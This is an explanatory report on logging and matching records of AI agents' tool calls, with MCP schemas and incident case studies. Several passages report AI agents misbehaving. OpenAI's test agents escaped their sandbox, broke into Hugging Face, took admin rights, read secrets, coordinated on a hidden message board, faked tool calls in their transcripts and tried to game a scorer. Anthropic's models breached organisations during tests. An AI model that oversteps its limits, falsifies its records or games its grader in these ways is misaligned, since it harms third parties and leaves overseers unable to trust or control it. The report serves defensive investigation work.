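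Refused attempts matter as much as approved ones. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text, and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule or found a way round it. They also point out that a policy question has three possible answers: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is too incomplete to tell. If the company requires a manager's approval for exports and no log has a field for approvals, all 50 reads fall into the third group.

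An approval record can leave out what the user was shown. According to Gruber and Hilgert, the conversation that OpenClaw saves to disk can contain reasoning and tool details that the user never saw. If the host logs only that Priya clicked "Allow", the team can't tell whether the prompt was "export 12 customers" or just "use customer tool", so the host should also save the text of the prompt.

Recording these decisions as they happen appears to add little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, checks each call against a policy and writes a signed record of the decision. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is tiny compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, though the attack results are weak evidence of how it would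 cope with attackers who adapt. It records the immediate caller but not the whole chain of delegation, so its records are much better for establishing how a call was checked than who authorised it.

### Matching three logs of the same call

Suppose that Priya's agent did make one of the 50 reads, on the morning of 13 October. Each of the three parties recorded it:

| | Host, on Priya's laptop | Server | Database |
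|---|---|---|---|
| Time | `2026-10-13T10:41:10+01:00` | `13/Oct/2026:09:41:12 +0000` | `2026-10-13 09:41:08 UTC` |
| Action | `tool: crm.export_customers` | `POST /mcp 200` | `SELECT * FROM customers` |
| Who | `user: pnair` | `sub=00u7f2` | `login=svc-crm` |
| Identifier | `call_83` | `req=5d1c` | `session 20417` |

The times look an hour apart because the host uses British Summer Time. After that correction, the database seems to have run the query two seconds before the agent asked for it, because the clocks disagree. The three identifiers have nothing in common. Like an ordinary web log, the server's line shows that a request arrived at `/mcp` but not which tool it was for. It does include `00u7f2`, Priya's ID in the company's login service, so the team can identify the person behind each database entry if it can match that entry to the right server entry.

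The server handles 1,200 calls an hour. Because of uncertainty in the clocks, the team can only place the right server entry within a 10-second window around the database entry. On average, 3.3 other calls fall in the same window. If calls arrive at random and independently, the chance that there are no others is e<sup>−3.33</sup>, or about 4%, so the team could match about 2 of the 50 reads to a single server call.

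Suppose the server also logs the tool's name, and `export_customers` makes up 10% of its traffic. The team can ignore the other 90% of calls, as long as no other tool could have produced the same database query. The average number of rival calls falls to 0.33, and the chance of a unique match rises to e<sup>−0.33</sup>, or about 72%, which gives about 36 firm matches. The current version of MCP puts the tool's name in an HTTP header, so logging it may take only a change to the web server's settings.

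With a shared trace ID, the team doesn't have to rely on the clocks. If the server passes the ID to the database, for example in a query comment, and both log it, the team can match all 50.

| What the logs allow | Other candidate calls in the window | Chance of a unique match | Firm matches out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time within 10 seconds | 3.3 | 4% | 2 |
| Time within 10 seconds, and tool name | 0.33 | 72% | 36 |
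| Time within 1 second | 0.33 | 72% | 36 |
| Time within 1 second, and tool name | 0.03 | 97% | 48 |
| Shared trace ID | 0 | 100% | 50 |

In this example, better clocks therefore help as much as the tool's name, and the two together work almost as well as a trace ID. At ten times the traffic, however, their match rate would fall from 97% back to 72%, while the trace ID would still match everything.

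These figures assume a busy server with evenly mixed traffic, and real traffic can make matching easier or harder. At night, with 60 calls an hour, matching by time alone would identify a single call about 85% of the time. Agents also tend to make several calls in quick succession for one request. If calls came in tight groups of four, each from one salesperson, the window would contain no one else's calls about 43% of the time. The team could then identify the right person far more often than 4% of the time, but would still have to choose between that person's own calls. Even a unique match isn't quite proof, because the server may have failed to log the call that caused the read.

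A team under pressure might pick one candidate from each window. Going by time alone, it would be right in about 14 of the 50 cases, without knowing which, and would blame the wrong salesperson in nearly all the others. Yun and colleagues measured this mistake, and here a person's job is at stake. The trace ID prevents it by recording the link, so the team doesn't have to infer it.

One experiment with several agents supports recording the links between events, though it did not use MCP. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) compared ways of identifying the agent responsible for an incident, under three protocols that agents use to communicate with each other. It measured them by F1 score, which penalises both wrong accusations and missed culprits. The protocols' own records scored 29.7%. They contained messages, state changes and results, but not the connections between them. Adding evidence that linked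 events across the agents raised the score to 95.5%. The researchers were testing their own system, so the gain may be overstated.

All the exports in one task share a trace ID, so the logs also need the span ID to show which call produced which read. The client supplies both IDs, and a malicious client could copy somebody else's. The server should therefore log the trace ID next to the login ID from the access token, which the client can't choose freely.

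### What a common schema fixes, and what it cannot

A common schema would remove much of the tedious work from this investigation. The same person appears in the three logs as `pnair`, `00u7f2` and, misleadingly, `svc-crm`, and each log uses a different time format. With agreed names and formats, one query could find every call that Priya's agent made on 13 October, even across a dozen servers from different suppliers. The team could reuse that query in the next incident, and new staff could understand the results without knowing each product.

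Renaming the fields would not help with the 4%, because the server never logged the tool's name and a standardised entry would still have that field empty. The database also has no trace ID, and there is no record of the email that Priya's assistant may have read. A schema can prompt developers to record these things in future, especially if it makes the fields compulsory, but it can't add them to the records of a past incident.

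Nian and colleagues prove that if a field needed to check a rule is missing from every log entry that could bear on it, nobody can decide from that record whether an agent followed the rule, however many other events the log contains. In the sales company, the missing approval field makes it impossible to tell whether any of the 50 exports had a manager's approval, and logging ten times as many calls in the same format wouldn't change that.

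A schema also can't ensure that logged values are correct. A standard entry might have `svc-crm` in its `user` field, a correctly formatted time from a clock that is four seconds slow, and a client name that nobody has checked. It would pass a format check and still mislead the investigator. The common query might even make the error harder to notice, since it would return 50 rows that all name the same user.

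Later analysis can sometimes make up for a missing record, but usually only if someone prepared for it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part of a shared document. The method correctly attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens, the short units of text that models process. It works on text but not on database reads, and developers have to switch it on before the agents write anything.

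## What poor records have cost investigators

When an agent does damage, days or months may pass before the people affected learn what happened and who was responsible. The delay can be longer if nobody kept a record, nobody read it, another company holds it, or two organisations have records of the same event with no shared identifier to match them. Only the last of these problems results directly from having no common standard, because a company can keep and read its own logs without agreeing a format with anyone else.

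Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 can be roughly compared by delay, measured from the first known act to the day when those affected could learn the cause.

| Incident | First known act | Those affected could learn the cause | Delay | MCP in the path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days | OpenAI's report doesn't mention it |
| An OpenAI agent opens files on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 84 days | No known role |
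| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 at the latest | 91 to 120 days | No known role |
| The `postmark-mcp` server copies users' emails to a stranger | 17 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 8 days | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot leaves file access out of the audit log | 4 July 2025 at the latest | 19 August 2025 | At least 46 days | No |

MCP is known to have played a part in only one of the five cases. The other four are still relevant because investigators need much the same records whichever protocol an agent uses.

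### Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to its technical report of 26 August, they got online anyway and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets.

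Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but didn't yet know which model powered the agent or who had launched it. Much of that record came from an outside code sandbox that the agent had used as a base, leaving its own logs there. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which used those logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The security firm HiddenLayer adds that Hugging Face combined them with its own logs.

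On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that the attack had come from OpenAI. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found one of OpenAI's hostnames and the same account at the outside service. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

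The stolen credentials, the hostname and the account each appeared in both companies' evidence, so they linked the two investigations as a trace ID is meant to, though nobody had planned this. If the agents had hidden their activity at the outside service, the investigations might have stayed separate for much longer.

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, although it had the agents' transcripts throughout and the evidence was in them. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be somewhat overstated, because a company can easily tune a monitor to catch an event it has already studied.

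Unmatched records can explain at most the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the phone call that settled the question, and probably less. When OpenAI later gathered transcripts for outside reviewers, it found many of them by searching for terms such as Hugging Face's domain names. A similar search on 17 July might have given the answer the same day, without Hugging Face's logs.

The harm from those days fell on OpenAI. The intrusion into Hugging Face was over by 13 July, but OpenAI's tests were still running. On 19 July agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 entries from a store of passwords and keys. If the two companies had compared hostnames and accounts on 17 July, OpenAI would probably have stopped the tests before that happened, though it isn't clear that Hugging Face had found the hostname by 17 July. Exchanging a list of suspicious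 hostnames would also have been enough, and wouldn't have required a common schema for tool calls.

**Earlier warnings.** Agents had been misusing Hugging Face well before July. On 26 May, in what OpenAI considers an unrelated piece of work, they wrote to the site under other people's logins. OpenAI's internal web proxy logged the first write at 20:04 UTC, and the August report made the event public 92 days later. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI also saw agents using the internet when they shouldn't have been.

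On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the internal store of software packages. The responders took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents, and rebuilt it. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

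People did read the alert in June. By OpenAI's account, the agents had improvised a message board to communicate with each other, and the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp that it existed or why it mattered. Responders had already noticed the board on 27 June, and a better log format wouldn't have got that knowledge to those leaders.

### What a well-supplied investigation still lacked

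OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the work of two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Few investigators will ever have so much material, so most of the difficulties this team met would be worse elsewhere.

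The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct these times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them with its own method, which it checked against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. At least some of the times therefore existed in another system, but OpenAI couldn't join them to the transcripts at scale. The sales company had the same problem with its three logs, though in this case one company owned all the data.

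Investigators also had trouble identifying agents. Many of the agents had used one shared credential for the package store, the same problem as with `svc-crm`, until OpenAI removed it from new workloads in early July. On the message board, agents used names they had chosen themselves. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name. A log with a proper agent ID would have prevented that mistake.

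METR also had to check how complete its evidence was. It picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the action that had written each one, and concluded that it held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part, often because the agent's computing environment had reset. Any investigator can repeat this test with little effort by taking effects that certainly happened and counting how many can be traced to logged actions.

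The records might also have been false. METR estimates that in over 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those monitors use a record other than the transcripts. Either way, a transcript that an agent can influence needs checking against a record made where the command runs.

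The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that stored the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered anything important.

The transcripts were so long, often many millions of tokens, that METR gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that METR didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

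Hugging Face hit a different obstacle when it sent its logs to commercial models, whose safety filters refused them because they were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, and estimated that the work took hours instead of the usual days. An organisation that expects to use AI to read its logs should check beforehand whether the model will accept them.

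The parties still explain the agents' motives differently. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to get them. METR, which had read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face couldn't have reached that conclusion from the agents' actions alone. METR's conclusion could also be wrong, since it rests on what the models wrote and partly on other models' interpretations of it.

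METR couldn't explain why many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, and it couldn't rule out a small contribution from models other than the two it identified. It didn't examine the events of 19 July, so the account of that day comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

The public story also changed as evidence came in. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported the use of four accounts on outside services and said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate. He argues that dated corrections like these preserve what each organisation knew at the time. Anyone reconstructing a response can use them as records.

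### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's test runs

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

Those 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done and the time it then took to tell the government. If OpenAI noticed late, the delay was mainly because nobody had read the record. If it noticed early, the government was waiting for a record that another company held. OpenAI's August report, published 69 days after the files were opened, is weak evidence about which happened. The company had by then searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour, but the report doesn't mention the portal. The search may have missed the incident, or OpenAI may have been handling it separately.

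The portal's own logs were probably of limited use, since an ordinary web log doesn't show whether a request came from an agent. Someone in Canberra who noticed the unusual visit in June would have had little reason to contact OpenAI.

OpenAI was much better placed. An agent has to give a page's address to open it, so the portal's address should be in the transcript of the run. An agent's operator can usually identify the victim from its own records, but the victim usually can't identify the agent. A logging standard that improved matching would help victims who have already noticed something, but the rest would still depend on the operator to read its own logs and contact them.

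Anthropic's case is similar. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, in runs dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. The first run went publicly undisclosed for 91 to 120 days, depending on its date in April, although Anthropic may have told the organisations sooner.

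Some record must have survived, because Anthropic could identify the models responsible and count the affected systems. Companies also normally save test transcripts, since they need them for scoring. The most likely cause of most of the delay is therefore that nobody had read the record for this purpose. As with the portal, the company could look up the victims in its own data, so it did not need to match its logs to theirs before warning them.

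### A malicious MCP server

Only one of the five incidents certainly involved MCP, and in that case an accurate log of the tool call would not have revealed the attack. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. An independent developer published `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through it. Early versions worked as promised. On 17 September 2025, the developer released version 1.0.16, which secretly sent a blind copy of every email to an address outside the user's control. Researchers at Koi Security, a firm that checks software packages, reported the change on 25 September. *Otto Support*, a series on MCP attacks by the security testing company Bishop Fox, uses the case to show what happens when the server itself is malicious.

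If an assistant used this server to email a contract to a client, the host's log would show a call with the right recipient, subject and text, followed by a result that correctly reported success. The server added the extra recipient after receiving the call, so the address appeared in neither the arguments nor, presumably, the result. A network gateway wouldn't have helped, because developers typically ran this package on their own machines. The copy did reach Postmark, whose records of sent mail were the obvious place to find it, but customers had no reason to look there for a recipient they hadn't added.

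Koi found the problem in the package's code, and no one is known to have detected it from a user's log. Eight days is short compared with the other incidents, and more logging by users would probably not have shortened it.

Good records would have helped each company work out afterwards which emails had leaked. To list them, a company needed the date it installed version 1.0.16 and the arguments of every later call. Nobody has established the total. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from download counts and guesses about how many people used the package and how much mail they sent.

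For the version, the host's record of which package it installed is better evidence than anything a malicious server puts in its own results.

### A gap in Microsoft's audit log

Microsoft 365 keeps an audit log that companies can use to check who opened which document. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, a researcher at the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, could summarise a file for a user without the access appearing in that log. He reported this to Microsoft, which fixed the problem on 17 August. Korman published his findings two days later and wrote that Microsoft had no plans to notify customers.

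This is the clearest case of a missing record. It was not an attack and may have had no victim. But a company that searched its log that spring to check whether a departing employee had read a confidential file might have got the wrong answer without knowing it. Nobody outside Microsoft can now tell which entries are missing, because the log looks the same whether an event went unrecorded or never happened.

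The log already had a well-documented format, maintained by one of the world's largest software companies, and customers paid for it as part of an audit product. Even so, the component that should have written an entry failed to do so. The practical defence is to have the agent open a known file, check that the entry appears, and repeat the test after each update.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. According to Bishop Fox, standard audit logs would have shown the theft as routine Copilot activity. A log can therefore record every action without helping investigators identify the harmful one.

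### How much a lack of matching explains

| Incident | Main cause of the delay | Days that unmatched records could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI had transcripts that nobody was reading for this | At most 4 of 9 |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI held the record, and may not have read it | None known |
| Anthropic's tests | Probably transcripts that nobody had read | None known |
| `postmark-mcp` | Nobody checked the email service's record | None |
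| Copilot | No record | None |

For the four incidents with a known starting date, the delays add up to between 192 and 221 days. Unmatched records account for at most four of those days, or about 2%. Better matching of records wouldn't have prevented any of the known losses at Hugging Face or among the users of `postmark-mcp`, but it might have prevented the damage to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

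The 2% is more a minimum than an estimate, because when nobody can match the records, the victim doesn't learn that an agent was involved and the case never reaches a list like this one. This nearly happened to Hugging Face. Without the phone call of 20 July, its report might still describe an attack by an unknown model. Three of the five cases also come from two AI companies that were testing their own models, kept detailed transcripts and chose to publish. An ordinary company's trouble is more likely to resemble the sales company's.

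Even so, the public cases give little evidence that a common schema would have sped up the slowest responses. In the two longest delays, a company first needed to read its own records and tell the people affected.

### What controlled experiments add

It is hard to say how a real investigation would have gone with better logs, because there is no control group. Experiments can vary the logs and hold the attack constant. The largest relevant one is *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers advanced persistent threats, long, multi-step intrusions usually carried out by well-resourced human groups. *APTInvestBench* contains 56 simulated attacks based on published reports and mixed with ordinary activity. Fewer than 0.07% of its 16.4 million log records belong to an attack. Each attack appears under up to seven conditions, giving 370 cases. One condition kept every log. The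 others kept only the logs from computers (endpoints), kept only those from the network, shortened the time that logs were held, sampled them, removed the records that proved a particular action, or removed harmless records as a control.

AI agents investigated the cases and had to cite specific records for each claim. The main comparisons used ten of the 56 attacks. On average, the 11 models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could prove, but cited enough for only 25.0%. When the researchers left only the endpoint logs, average citation coverage fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But the agents no longer adequately supported 35.5% of the actions they had properly supported with the full logs, even though the remaining logs could still prove those actions.

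Both figures can be true because gains offset losses. Suppose either set of logs could prove 1,000 attack actions, and the agents support 250 of them with full logs, in line with the overall average. With endpoint logs alone, they lose about 89 of the 250. The total falls by only 16, so they must gain about 73 actions that they didn't support with full logs. A manager who looked only at the total would think the missing network logs hardly mattered, but the security team would have a substantially different account of the attack.

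The study doesn't support attributing the 35.5% to missing logs, because those actions were still provable by design. In a stricter comparison, the researchers kept only actions for which the relevant evidence was identical in both conditions, and coverage still fell with all four of the agent programs they tested. The investigators were therefore largely at fault, because they followed different trails when the surrounding logs changed. Some of the turnover may also be chance, because each comparison is between two separate runs of an agent.

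With the full logs, 70.1% of the provable actions needed at least two records as proof. In a typical example, one log identifies a file's creator only by a process number, and a second log shows which program had that number. Neither record is enough unless the two share an identifier. This supports the case for common identifiers, though the study tested AI investigators on simulated logs of ordinary attacks, not human investigators or the logs of AI agents.

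**Testing the logs of agents.** Yun and colleagues used agents' own logs from the simulated bank described earlier, where Sonnet often guessed which record an agent had cited. They ran 694 tasks, many with a malicious instruction planted in a document, and used fixed rules to decide whether the agent had done something its user hadn't authorised. The rules identified 23 incidents and 394 harmless runs but left 277 runs (40%) unresolved, even though the researchers had saved every tool call and result, which is more than most companies would have.

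Of the 23 incidents, only three had a recorded link between the first harmful action and an earlier input that could have caused it. The agents had been told to list their inputs before each action, so these were close to the best conditions for agents reporting their own sources. The researchers tried to confirm one link by removing the suspect input and running the task again. The incident didn't recur, but it also didn't recur when they left the input in, so the experiment couldn't confirm the link.

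They also checked whether a short written explanation from the agent would help a model identify the source of an action. The answers were the same with and without the explanation in 642 of the 694 runs, and in 607 of those the model named no source either way. This measures whether answers changed, not whether they were right, but it gives no reason to think an agent's own account can replace the underlying records.

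When the researchers added the table that links each label to a record, both of the models they used as readers gave more answers that the evidence supported. Replacing the labels with unique codes, without the table, brought no consistent improvement, so tidier identifiers alone may not fix matching.

**A bare log and a full one.** Bishop Fox built a smaller demonstration that does use MCP, a deliberately insecure customer-support server that writes two logs of every tool call. In its example, an agent uses a web-fetching tool to request an internal address that no support tool should visit.

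| Question | Bare log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool ran, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| In which session? | Yes | Yes |
| What address did it fetch? | No | Yes |
| Was the address inside the company's own network? | No | Yes |
| Did the server pass on the caller's credential? | No | Yes |
| What came back? | Only that the call succeeded | Status, size and a digest |
| Did a policy check allow it? | No | Yes |

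In the bare log, the fetch is one line ending in `status=ok`, exactly like the line for a visit to a help page. In the full log, an analyst could find it by searching for internal addresses. The digest, a short fingerprint computed from the content, can confirm that a particular known document came back, but nobody can recover the document from it.

Bishop Fox points out that the full log also has gaps. One debugging tool takes no arguments, so even its detailed entry shows little more than the fact that somebody ran it. Another tool resets passwords and writes the temporary ones to a separate file that the log doesn't cover, so an investigator who treated the log as complete would miss that file.

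This comparison comes from a firm that sells security testing, and it uses a server that the firm wrote to be attacked. The firm didn't time any investigators or count how many attacks they solved with each log. But both logs describe the same call over the same protocol, so the comparison does show that the difference between them can come entirely from what the server's developer chooses to write.

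### Survey figures and the missing price

Bishop Fox also quotes a survey of 919 organisations in regulated industries, in which most reported confirmed or suspected incidents involving AI agents and few reported full visibility of what their agents did. It doesn't name the sponsor or explain how the respondents were chosen. The survey also groups suspected incidents with confirmed ones, which a company with poor logs may find especially hard to tell apart. Its percentages are therefore a poor basis for judging how common bad records are or how much harm they do.

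None of these incident reports or experiments gives a cost for missing or unmatched agent records. The closest figure is METR's estimate that it used roughly $400,000 of AI computing credits, which it received free, in addition to the three investigators' time. Most of the credits went towards reading an enormous number of transcripts, and METR doesn't say how much it spent reconstructing the missing timestamps. To measure the effect of poor records, a researcher would need to give several teams the same agent incident with different sets of logs, then compare how long they took and how often they blamed the wrong person. The sales company's 50 database reads would make a reasonable test case.

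## Choosing among the proposed common schemas

No finished standard yet specifies what a record of an MCP tool call should contain, but two schemas are developed enough to use. OpenTelemetry's conventions are for engineers tracing an operation through their systems, while the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is for security teams that want events from many products in one format. OWASP and Microsoft have published narrower schemas for agents, and the standards bodies ISO and IEC are finishing a general standard on logging in AI systems.

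An organisation like the sales company, with its 50 unexplained database reads, would probably do best to record tool calls with OpenTelemetry and add the few fields that its conventions lack. It should convert the records to OCSF only if its security team already searches in that format.

| Proposal | Maintainer | Built for | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions for generative AI and MCP | OpenTelemetry | Engineers who trace operations | "Development"; no official release from the new repository by 21 August 2026 |
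| OCSF, with a profile for AI operations | OCSF project, under the Linux Foundation | Security teams that combine many products' logs | Version 1.8.0 came out on 16 March 2026; the ITU did not ratify OCSF in June |
| Agent Observability Standard | OWASP | Mapping agents' actions to OpenTelemetry and OCSF | No stated maturity level |
| Agent Event schema | Microsoft | Searches in its own SIEM, Sentinel | Version 0.1.0 in May 2026 |
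| ISO/IEC 24970 | ISO and IEC | Logging in AI systems generally | Final draft in September 2026 |

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry formed a group for generative AI in April 2024 and added MCP in version 1.39 of its conventions, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*. (Greptime sells a database for this kind of data.) MCP's maintainers now point developers to OpenTelemetry for structured records. Four fields describe a tool call:

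- `gen_ai.operation.name`, with the value `execute_tool`
- `gen_ai.tool.name`, the name of the tool
- `mcp.method.name`, with the value `tools/call`
- `mcp.protocol.version`, the version of MCP in use

OpenTelemetry's *MCP* also lists `mcp.session.id`, but calls under the current version of MCP have no session identifier. `gen_ai.conversation.id` is a better way to group an agent's calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends that logging libraries fill it in when the host has it readily available.

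The span for the agent's whole run contains the conversation ID and the agent's name, ID and version. Each model request and each tool call has its own span beneath it. A team that keeps only the tool-call spans therefore loses the agent's version.

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out the content that investigators most need. It advises libraries to record a tool's arguments and results only if the company's privacy policy permits it. The system prompt and the messages sent to the model are also opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that the messages probably contain personal data. It advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. If the sales company switched on OpenTelemetry and changed nothing else, its logs would show that Priya's agent called `export_customers`, but not the arguments or the emails that the model had read.

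Many libraries use one setting, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, to turn on the capture of message content. The company can then store the text on the span, where anyone with access to traces can read it, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. Greptime reports that the conventions recommend separate storage in production when the text is sensitive or long. Separate storage also lets the company give investigators access to the text without giving it to every engineer.

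The client and the server can each write a span for the same call, and both spans contain the tool's name, so a search for `export_customers` might return 100 spans for 50 exports. Counting only the server's spans avoids this if every server writes them. `gen_ai.tool.name` is a better search term than the span's own name because it stays the same whichever library creates the span. An MCP library names the span `tools/call export_customers`, but if another library has already recorded the call as `execute_tool export_customers`, the MCP library should add its fields to that span instead of creating a second one.

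OpenTelemetry's generative AI and MCP conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project no longer maintains the old page, so developers who follow an old link may build on outdated names.

Several products already use the conventions. Greptime considers the library for OpenAI's Python SDK the most mature, and says there are community libraries for Anthropic, Cohere and AWS Bedrock. It lists Datadog, a monitoring service, among the first commercial products to read the newer format.

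### OCSF and the ITU

OCSF sorts security events into classes, such as Authentication, Email Activity and API Activity, each with its own set of fields. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that OCSF has more than 1,280 contributors from 200 organisations. Its author led OCSF's founding, so he has a stake in its success.

Version 1.8.0 added `ai_operation`, a profile (an optional set of fields) for events that involve AI. AWS says it covers the model, token usage and the roles in a conversation. These fields would help the sales company identify which model was running, but not who asked for an export or what the model had read beforehand.

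lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a third-party listing of the development version of OCSF 1.9, includes two other objects that matter for AI agents. The Authorization Result object can hold the outcome of a permission check, which OpenTelemetry's agent conventions have no field for. The Agent object refers to a security sensor installed on a computer, so an analyst who searches OCSF data for AI agents may find antivirus software instead.

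According to AWS, members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, supported OCSF in December 2025 and planned to ratify it as an international standard by June 2026. It wasn't ratified on schedule. The ITU's security group met in Geneva from 1 to 10 June, and the decisions listed in ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) don't include the OCSF draft, which the ITU calls X.icd-schemas. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025), which covers the December meeting, doesn't list a decision on it either. Members may well have spoken in its favour in December, but the published record doesn't show the formal support that AWS describes.

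The ITU's project is older than OCSF. The ITU added *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions* (2019) to its work programme in September 2019, and in 2025 still listed it as under study and low priority. In late August 2026 its members were still disputing the text. The United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco proposed a tenth revision in *X.icd-schemas* (2026), which would align the draft with OCSF 1.9.0 and repair its list of event classes. A day earlier, Russia had filed *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026). The ITU restricts both papers to its members.

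The group scheduled smaller meetings for September, which may have moved the draft forward, and its next full meeting is in January 2027. A supplier that describes OCSF as an ITU standard should be able to give the number of the approved text. A security team has no reason to wait for ratification, which wouldn't add any fields and would matter mainly to governments and buyers that require ITU standards.

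### OWASP's Agent Observability Standard

OWASP's standard complements the other two by showing developers how to express an agent's actions in them. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* treats a tool call as an event in OCSF's API Activity class and gives three complete examples. The examples are a useful starting point because they include the server, the arguments, the model and the agent's version, but a developer who copied them would get records that are hard to search.

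The examples put the tool's name in different fields. In one, `api.operation` contains the MCP method, `tools/call`, and the tool's name is in a section named `unmapped`. In another, `api.operation` contains the tool's name. If two developers followed different examples, a search for a tool's name in `api.operation` would find the calls from one developer's server and miss those from the other's. `correlation_uid` is also inconsistent, since it holds the ID of a single tool execution in one example and a trace ID in another.

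All three examples also use activity code 1, which means "Create" in OCSF's API Activity class. OWASP relabels the code "Agent Tool Use" or something similar. A security team that searches for newly created records would therefore get every tool call, including those that only read data. An export should have code 2, "Read".

The most serious problem for an investigator is that OWASP puts the agent in `actor.user`, where other security events identify a person or an account. None of the examples identifies the human the agent was working for or records whether a policy allowed the call.

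Much of the useful detail, including the arguments and the agent's reasoning, is under `unmapped`, OCSF's section for values that have no standard field. Suppliers choose their own names there, so two of them could both follow OCSF correctly and still record the same arguments under different names.

### Microsoft's schema for agents

Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, uses a family of common formats called ASIM. Functions called parsers convert each product's logs into these formats so that one query can search all of them. Microsoft has added a format for AI agents, with fields such as `ToolName`, `ModelName`, `EventSessionId` and `EventThoughtProcessDetails`, which holds the model's reasoning.

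The Sentinel schema's best feature is that it has separate fields for the agent and the person, `SrcAgentId` and `ActorUsername`. If the sales company used Sentinel, an analyst could search for everything any agent had done for Priya. That works only if the product that wrote the log recorded her name, which the schema doesn't require. All seven mandatory fields record general facts about the event, such as its start time and the product that reported it, so a record with no agent, tool or user would still be valid.

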